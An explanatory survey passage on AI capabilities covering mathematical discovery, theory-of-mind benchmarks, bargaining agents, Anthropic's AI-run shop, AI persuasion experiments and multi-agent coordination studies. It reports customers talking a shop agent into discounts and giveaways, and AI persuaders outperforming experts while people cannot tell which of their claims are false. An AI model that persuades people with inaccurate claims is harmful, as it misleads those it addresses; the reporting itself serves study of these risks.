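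Other results come closer. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. In Boden's terms the solution arguably combines familiar ideas, but it meets the test of usefulness. The October proof about the zeta function contains a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, though the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving the theorem without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

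The lack of a clear example yet is only weak evidence that AI can't produce a rule-changing idea, because people rarely produce them either. If one good paper in 10,000 introduced a new framework, a collection of 722 would have a 7% chance of containing at least one. At one in 1,000, the chance would be 51%. Nobody knows the true rate, and researchers may need years to recognise such an idea. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain several, but mathematicians first have to extract them from 17 million lines of code.

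The way the loop selects ideas could be a more serious obstacle. Autoresearch discards any change that lowers the score, and a new framework will often perform worse at first than a method that people have refined for decades. Lean accepts an unfamiliar proof if it is valid, but it can't identify a promising definition that hasn't led to a theorem yet. Developers could continue several unfinished lines of work at once, as OpenAI did with its groups of agents, but somebody then has to judge which ones deserve more time.

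### Choosing the problem

People chose the problem in every case above, and sometimes they decided much more. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a simpler version that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. His decision may have prevented a great deal of fruitless searching.

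OpenAI also relied on information from people in choosing the Millennium problems. It started work on them after hearing a rumour that others had solved two. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. Even an inaccurate rumour can be useful, because it suggests that a problem is worth trying now.

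None of this shows that AI can't choose problems, because developers have mostly given their systems famous ones, whose solution would impress mathematicians, and haven't asked them to find their own. Choosing among known problems also matters less as attempts become cheaper, because there is less need to guess in advance which ones can be solved. At $100 to $1,000 each, trying all 4,000 would cost between $400,000 and $4 million if failures cost as much as successes. But a list of open problems already reflects a great deal of human judgement about what is worth knowing, and Erdős is famous partly for the problems he posed.

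Besides choosing the problem, people still check that formal statements mean what they should and work out why a theorem is true. Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out. But AI is taking over some of the checking. Torres reports that when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, readers using AI models identified problems in it within about eight hours.

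To test how well models choose problems, experts and models could each propose 100 new problems, and other researchers could work on them without knowing who had proposed which. Evaluators would then compare how many problems from each group led to further work. A clear answer might take a decade, so developers could not use this test as a training signal the way they use a proof checker.

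## Social reasoning, bargaining and persuasion

The outcome of a negotiation, unlike the validity of a proof, depends on what the other side believes and wants. Inferring those beliefs and desires takes theory of mind, which psychologists often test with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child or model being tested must say where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally believes the marble is still there. Answering "the box" confuses her belief with the marble's actual location.

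The story gets harder if Sally secretly watches through the window. She knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. An observer has to track Anne's belief about Sally's belief to predict that Anne will be surprised when Sally walks straight to the box.

### Stating a belief and using it

A model can correctly state what someone believes but fail to predict what they will do, or predict it and still act badly on the prediction. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests the first two abilities separately, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so she will pay, and that is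 reasonable. Each question has two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Knows what Mary believes | Predicts what she does | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score far below 50% means that the model is consistently making the same mistake rather than guessing. It seems to judge Mary using information that she doesn't have. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even after reasoning step by step. Newer models don't reliably avoid this mistake, since GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, which is almost a year older.

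Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about Mary's knowledge raised its score from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. With the same reminder, GPT-4o still got only 42% of the judgements right. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed little. Much of the failure therefore comes from not recalling the belief when it is needed.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tried reminders, worked examples and brief extra training on three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score from 29% to 63%. Worked examples raised it to 66% but lowered the judgement score from 26% to 14%, so a remedy for one task can harm another. According to Saxena and colleagues, such gains show that the ordinary test understated what the model could do, but the reminders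 and examples may have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

Leading models of autumn 2026 still have trouble reasoning about more complicated beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested them in September on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 45.6%. The paper's own method, HopTrace, raised all three to between 70% and 73%. Since the weakest model caught up with the others, how a model works through these questions seems to matter more than which model it is. The paper didn't request extended thinking in its main runs, so the scores probably understate what these models can do.

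### Familiar plots and reworded stories

The Sally and Anne story appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can learn that the right answer is the place where the object used to be. A small change to the story can expose this shortcut. If the box is made of glass, Sally sees the marble as soon as she returns, and the usual answer is wrong. Gu and colleagues cite work by Tomer Ullman (2023) in which small changes like this affected the results.

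A model that fails a reworded story may still understand beliefs. In the glass version, for example, it may have overlooked the fact that people can see through glass. Changing the names and objects doesn't make a test new if phrases like "unknown to Amy" still give the answer away. SimpleToM avoids such phrases, but models' scores on it still varied widely between settings. Models predicted behaviour much better in stories about health products, possibly because safety training makes them alert to the topic, which has nothing to do with understanding beliefs.

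Games avoid some of these problems because they have no stock plot. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players different professions and the same four words, and asked them to pick the same word without communicating. For example, a chef and a carpenter might be given "oven", "saw", "table" and "water". If each knows the other's profession, "table" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows, the chef should pick "saw", because the carpenter has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, the neutral word "water" is best.

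Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word in nearly all games of the first two types, but it did poorly when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models found the word in only 20–30% of games when one player knew the other's profession. Random choices would put both players on the expected word in one game out of 16 (about 6%), so these models had some skill, but not much. Gemini's lead calls for some caution because it was the only full-size frontier model in the test, and it wrote the ten scenarios and judged the players' reasoning.

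### Acting on what others know

Acting well is the hardest of the three abilities to test, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to other minds. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne story by telling the agent what the characters should end up believing. The agent had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to give Sally a false belief about where the marble was, it had to get her out of the room before moving the marble.

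GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It also did about as well at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about the same situations, which counts against the idea that models can only talk about beliefs. The other models were less consistent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task. At those odds, if it succeeded on 90% of the true-belief tasks, it would succeed on about 60% of the false-belief ones.

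The comparison with humans is useful but imperfect, because people used a visual click-and-drag interface while the models issued commands, and because Slater and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two basic tasks. People's performance varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between stating what other agents know and acting on it, in a simulated household where agents had to complete tasks with private information and few messages. On the hard tasks, seven models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about other agents' knowledge, but none completed any task in all three runs. This criterion is very strict, since an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would meet it on only 6% of tasks if its runs were independent.

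The generator that produced the hard tasks also worked from examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the standard tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions, so it acted better than it reported. Juneja and colleagues attribute most failures to breakdowns in how cooperating agents share information, which is partly a teamwork problem. Many models show a gap between stating and acting, but its size depends heavily on the task, and it sometimes disappears.

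### Dividing a surplus

In bargaining, each side gains by guessing the other's limit and hiding its own. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and it costs the seller 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain 40. At a price of 90, the buyer gains 10 and the seller gains 30.

Now suppose the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit and thinks it is equally likely to be 100 or 75. Asking 75 always produces a sale and a profit of 15. Asking 95 produces a profit of 35 half the time and no sale otherwise, for an average profit of 17.5. The higher price is better for the seller, but it reduces the average combined surplus from 27.5 to 20. A fair test of bargaining therefore has to count failed deals as well as good prices. It should also check whether an agent reveals its own limit, because a buyer who truthfully says "I can pay 100" may well end up paying it.

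In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents tended to achieve better results, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. The agents negotiated with other AI agents, so the results may not carry over to human opponents.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) added the problem of finding somebody to trade with. It simulated a market where customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents and paid for services. The best models came close to the greatest possible total benefit when the search gave them ideal options, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models were strongly biased towards the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a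 better offer. An agent that accepts the first offer never learns what the next seller would have charged, so its customer pays too much even if the agent judges the first seller perfectly. The models date from 2025, and requiring agents to collect several offers might remove much of the bias.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's Project Vend tested whether a model could deal with the same customers for weeks. In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while the AI safety company Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. It was good at finding unusual products but lost money. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts.

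The shop couldn't afford to grant discounts routinely, though each one may have seemed friendly. If an item costs $8 and sells for $10, a 25% discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out that almost all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it started again within days.

The shop did better in its second phase, according to Anthropic's December 2025 report. Newer Claude models ran it, with tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, and a second agent acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything. But both agents were ready to agree to a contract for future delivery of onions at a fixed price until an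 employee told them that US law bans onion futures. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the agent into giving its goods away.

Many of these customers enjoyed trying to trick the shop, and Anthropic didn't test a human shopkeeper under the same conditions. Still, the two phases suggest that a model can get much better at business and remain vulnerable to persistent customers, and that fixed procedures can partly make up for this weakness.

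### Persuading strangers

Current AI can beat experts in at least one social task, persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found this in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The effects below are in points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

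| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The table pools several experiments, but in the debaters' own experiment the AI led by 6.0 points. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still led by 4.1 points.

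In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Typing may also have suited the canvassers less than talking to donors.

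The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds for 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, who were some of the world's best. The number of factual claims in a typical conversation fell from 37 to 12, and across 13 groups of persuaders this number accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This correlation doesn't prove that using more claims made persuaders more persuasive, but it fits the result of limiting the AI.

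The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Beyond one conversation

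Persuasion of this kind may require surprisingly little theory of mind. In the policy experiments, the AI had instructions to provide information, and a persuader who makes 37 claims has a good chance of including one that matters to the listener without knowing which one will. The goal is also explicit, the relevant facts are mostly public, and everything the AI needs to remember fits in its prompt.

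Mistakes also matter much more in a long relationship. A persuader who offends one stranger in fifty loses little on average, but an assistant with a 2% chance of seriously damaging trust in each conversation has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in fifty conversations with the same person. It also has to remember promises and notice when the person's wishes change. The persuasion experiments paired strangers, so they didn't test these abilities, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

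Unstated norms are hard for AI models because nobody puts them in the prompt. Most shopkeepers know that a regular customer's joke isn't an order and that doing one customer a favour leads others to expect the same. Models' training data describes such norms, but the models have to recall them without a reminder. Carrying out a shared plan also requires keeping track of what each partner knows as the work proceeds, and one missing message can ruin the plan.

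Training probably adds to the difference, because long relationships, like company strategy, give developers little quick feedback to train on. Long tests are also expensive, so evidence of weakness is thin, and it is often unclear whether AI is weak at long relationships or just untested. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 papers on systems that interpret human behaviour from video or sound. All the systems perceived social signals and 95% reasoned about them, but only 42% took part in social interaction, and few of the studies followed people over time.

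### Social intelligence in the eyes of users

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 200 American adults. Of these, 89% had dealt with an AI agent that they considered socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot, and 63.5% agreed that current agents have social intelligence. The participants were online volunteers who had first read a definition of the term, so the figures may not hold for Americans in general.

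Mathur and colleagues found that people judged an agent's social intelligence mostly by how it behaves in conversation. The belief most closely associated with seeing agents as socially intelligent was that they recognise and respond well to emotions. When participants described in their own words what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, 36% mentioned handling a conversation well, but only 12% mentioned remembering things from one session to the next. An agent can therefore seem socially intelligent without the abilities that a long relationship requires. People were also more willing to have such agents available to others than to use them themselves.

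The persuasion experiments show that such impressions reveal little. People who discussed donations with the AI found it more empathetic than the professional canvassers, although it was instructed to give facts about what a donation achieves. In the policy conversations, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

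## Teams of a few AI agents

Two agents that write parts of the same program have to make the parts fit together, although each knows only some of what the other is doing. A team does better than one agent only if it gains more from dividing the work than it loses in combining the parts.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a company wants to know whether it should buy a rival. Developers could arrange a few agents in four main ways:

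- Independent agents each study the whole question, and the majority answer wins. Nothing passes between them, and only their final answers reach the program that counts the votes.
- A coordinator sends one worker to read the accounts, another the lawsuits and a third the news, then combines their findings. Instructions pass down and summaries pass up.
- In an open discussion, all the agents read each other's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, also describe debates in which agents argue opposing sides and another agent picks the winner.
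- In a pipeline, one agent collects the facts, the next analyses them and the last writes the report. Each works mainly from what the one before it produced. Early systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT split software development into stages like this, with agents in roles such as product manager and programmer.

A single agent can use its whole record, but a coordinator has only the workers' reports. If a worker reading lawsuits leaves out a pending claim, the coordinator can't take it into account.

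### Gains from voting and losses from handovers

Suppose three independent agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If their errors always coincide, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. If all three give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors. Voting can also lower accuracy when the agents are weak. If three independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

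With a reliable automatic test in place of the vote, three independent agents at 70% would succeed 97.3% of the time.

Each handover between agents makes a pipeline more likely to fail. If 20 handovers each have an independent 95% chance of success, all of them succeed only 36% of the time. If a checker finds and repairs four out of five faulty handovers, the figure rises to 82%.

Communication also takes effort. Three agents form 3 pairs that might need to communicate, and ten agents form 45. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens teams used to build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the team grew. Tokens per agent don't measure total use or the quality of the result, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

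### Fourteen kinds of failure

The usual baseline is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 1,600 records of teams built with seven popular frameworks. It sorts their failures into fourteen kinds in three groups:

- System design: ignoring the task's requirements, ignoring the assigned role, repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
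- Misalignment between agents: restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- Verification: stopping too early, checking too little, and checking wrongly.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that 79% of these failures came from specification and coordination, and contrasts this with limitations of the underlying model. The distinction isn't that clear, because a lone agent can also repeat steps, lose its history or stop too early. The list therefore doesn't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided. The models studied are also long out of date.

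### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents. They ran nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task with the same tools and prompts. The teams had three workers, plus a coordinator in some arrangements. The table shows the relative difference between each team's success rate and the single agent's.

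| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Coordinator | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The losses of the independent agents don't count against voting, because these teams took no vote. A program simply joined their answers together.

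Financial analysis gained most from teams of agents because it divides into separate tasks. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

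Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It is plausible that coordination helps less as single agents improve, since a better agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix. But the 45% threshold comes from dividing two estimated coefficients, one of which can't be distinguished from zero. Coordinators also did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where the single agents' success rate was well below 45%.

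It isn't clear that the budgets were equal either. The paper says that it matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but it reports three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents as for teams with a coordinator, although their overall success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%). With equal totals, successes per token would have been almost identical too. If the teams used more tokens, the table makes them look better than they would on an equal budget.

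Kim and colleagues tested the newest models in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, only on web research. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%. The equation fitted to the older models had predicted that a team with both a coordinator and discussion would be best for all three models, but that arrangement was best for none of them.

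### Two agents, one program

Software is hard for teams because two pieces of code that each work alone can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same program. The agents can exchange messages, but each works on its own copy and can't see the other's code. The benchmark then merges their edits and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent assigned both features.

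Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never agreed on which parameter values to use.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, part of that fall comes from having more features to deliver rather than from teamwork. If each feature succeeded independently, a team that delivers two features 68.6% of the time would deliver three 57% of the time and four 47% of the time, but the measured rates are clearly lower.

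Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams, which usually benefit from extra members, but they didn't test people on these tasks. Most of the features started from changes of under 200 lines, so splitting them saves little work. Two programmers who couldn't see each other's code might also do worse than one. The percentages are uncertain because *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. Broken tasks would probably lower both scores, so they don't explain the gap.

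Newer models show a similar gap. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. In a conflicting pair, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. In a complementary pair, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. The table shows token use relative to one agent with both requests.

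| Arrangement | Conflicting requests solved | Complementary requests solved | Tokens, conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
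| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Three open models, each in two harnesses, showed the same pattern. The unaware agent pairs scored low partly because Mediratta and colleagues kept only conflicting task pairs whose separate reference solutions failed when merged. The poor results of agents that could exchange messages are more informative, since those agents had a chance to prevent the conflict.

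Working in turn avoids most of the loss, but each attempt takes longer. Suppose each request takes an hour, attempts are independent, and the team notices a failure immediately and starts again. For conflicting requests, two agents working in turn need an average of 3.7 hours per success, while two unaware agents working simultaneously need 6.3. For complementary requests, the averages are 2.6 and 1.8 hours, so working simultaneously can be faster despite failing more often.

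### A research system, a compiler and a port

In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which the company described in June 2025, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 splits a question and sends several Claude Sonnet 4 agents to search for different parts of the answer. On the company's internal test, the team scored 90% higher than Opus 4 alone. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. People wrote the rules for dividing questions after early versions started as many as 50 agents for simple questions.

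In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The project used just under $20,000 of computing. The new compiler still relied on an existing one, GCC, for one part of starting Linux, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC.

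The compiler team had no coordinator and exchanged no messages. An agent claimed a job by adding a small file to the shared repository, and if two claimed the same job, the version-control software made the second choose another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test, they all found the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different subset of the remaining files. The agents wrote the code, but he designed the tests and worked out how to divide the work.

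One engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another language in 11 days. Ports suit agents particularly well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and they can translate many of its files separately.

The two software projects had work that agents could divide among themselves, automatic tests that showed when a piece was finished, and a shared repository where every agent could see the current code. The research system had only the first of these in full, but search results are much easier to combine than code. If two agents find the same fact, the duplication wastes some tokens but doesn't harm the report.

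Teams can also achieve similar results at very different costs. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), teams built an instant-messaging application from scratch. The best run with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 out of 100 and cost about $654, while the best with GPT-5.5 scored 96 and cost $138.

A model that plans other parts of teamwork well may still struggle to divide the work. *CoCoBench* (2026) has a model plan the actions of several agents in a simulated physical setting. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 90–97% of tasks that tested ordering, shared access or handovers, but only 57% of those that tested who should do what. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 38% of the division tasks. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89%, so the difficulty may lie partly in how the larger models approach these particular tasks.

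### Social reasoning, specification or software

Khatua and colleagues blame weak social intelligence for the failures on CooperBench. They read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to agents that had heard their partner's plan but worked as if it didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't keep its commitments, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because nobody answered a question. The first group looks like poor theory of mind. But the agents also couldn't see each other's code, so they had no way to check whether a partner had done what it promised.

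The experiment with Opus 4.8 suggests that missing information matters more. Agents that could message each other solved 20% of conflicting requests, but 56% when each was also given the other's request, close to the single agent's 62%. Some agents given both requests may have done both jobs themselves. A good colleague would also have shared its request in its first message, so it is hard to separate poor specification from poor communication. Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents usually discussed the right subjects but often read messages too late, and sometimes each left the other to merge their work.

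Agents that fail to coordinate sometimes seem to lack the habit more than the ability. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store without telling them to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 valid simulated worlds. In a replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50 out of 50 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 4 out of 50, though the two Claude models had run at different effort settings in the original experiment. Most of the variation came from whether agents wrote anything in the store, which a harness could require them to do.

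Du and colleagues' system, Relic, enforces rules of this kind. For example, if interface changes repeatedly cause trouble, the agents can propose a rule that another agent must review every interface change. Once the team adopts the rule, the software assigns the reviewer and checks for the required evidence. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26, a pair without Relic solved 13, and a pair with Relic solved 28. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Terra, new team members scored 25.4% on correct program behaviour without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

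This is the best evidence that missing coordination software causes much of the loss. All three CooperBench conditions used the same model, and the software more than doubled the pair's score. Better social reasoning might have had the same effect, but the pair didn't need it to catch up with a single agent. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that coordination was a central problem for multi-agent systems decades before LLMs. With LLMs, agents now agree on their roles in ordinary language, and nothing checks these agreements automatically.

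The evidence that teams outperform one agent on the same budget is much weaker. Relic's lead of two tasks out of 47 could easily be luck, and its developers ran the test. On ten larger software projects, they gave every arrangement the same number of steps but different numbers of tokens. A single agent completed 8.2% of the groups of requirements, using 3.4 million tokens per run. An ordinary team of eight completed 16.0% with 45.2 million, and a team with Relic completed 19.8% with 7.3 million. The team with Relic clearly did better than the ordinary team, but the single agent might have come closer to its result with twice the tokens.

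Detecting small differences between teams also takes many repetitions. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of sharing information on 29 tasks that both had failed at first. On the second try, each did better than the other on five tasks, and they tied on 19. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same information about 100 prediction-market questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that no arrangement was significantly better than another.

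## Large organisations of AI agents

In a team of eight agents, each member can read what all the others write. In an organisation of 1,000, a member who received one message a day from every colleague would do little but read. Linking every pair would take 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 links, while a hierarchy needs only 999, one between each member except the head and their superior. If managers have up to ten subordinates each, the 889 members at the bottom are three links away from the head. If a report keeps only 80% of what matters each time it passes along a link, the head learns about half of what matters in reports from the bottom (0.8³ = 51%), and instructions may lose just as much on the way down.

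A large group can work on many things at once, hold more knowledge than any one member could learn, and outlive its members. It has collective intelligence only if these gains exceed what it loses in communication.

### How human organisations cope

Human organisations rely on institutions, the rules and procedures that govern how people share information and make decisions. Suppose a nurse has to give a patient a drug prescribed by a doctor she has never met. She knows from the doctor's role that he is allowed to prescribe it, and she finds the dose in the patient's record. If the dose looks wrong, the ward's norms allow her to phone him, even though he outranks her. She trusts him partly because the hospital checked his qualifications and he could lose his licence for misconduct. Because they don't need to know each other, this works about as well with 1,000 staff as with ten.

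Institutions also align people's private motives with the group's needs. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) lists storytelling, reputation, punishment and economic incentives as ways of doing this.

Groups of people handle information badly. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member knows some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a review of 65 such studies, which found that groups talked much more about the facts everyone already had and were far less likely to find the answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. A fair test would therefore compare AI organisations with real human ones, which also fail to use much of what their members know.

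### Social life as a source of new data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues have a more ambitious reason for putting AI agents into societies. They argue that progress in AI increasingly depends on generating new data, because models have already been trained on much of what people have written. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped lead to quantum physics.

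An agent that learns by acting generates its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon finds behaviour that works and repeats it, so it stops seeing anything new. Other agents can prevent this by changing its world. If a trader finds a cheap supplier and rivals copy her, she loses her advantage and has a reason to look for a new one. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope this will lead to compounding innovation, in which each innovation creates the opportunity for the next.

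Competition also provides opponents of the right strength. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn nothing from them, but two beginners can improve together. Social learning spreads a skill to agents that would never have discovered it themselves. Cumulative culture adds to knowledge over generations through language and teaching, so an engineer today can start from calculus without having to invent it.

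The premise that AI needs new data is fairly well supported. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that model sizes are growing faster than the supply of new text, but they describe ways around the shortage that don't require a society of agents. A model can use extra computing to improve its own answers and then train on them, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. The verified proofs of 2026 are also new data, and they can be trusted because a program checked them.

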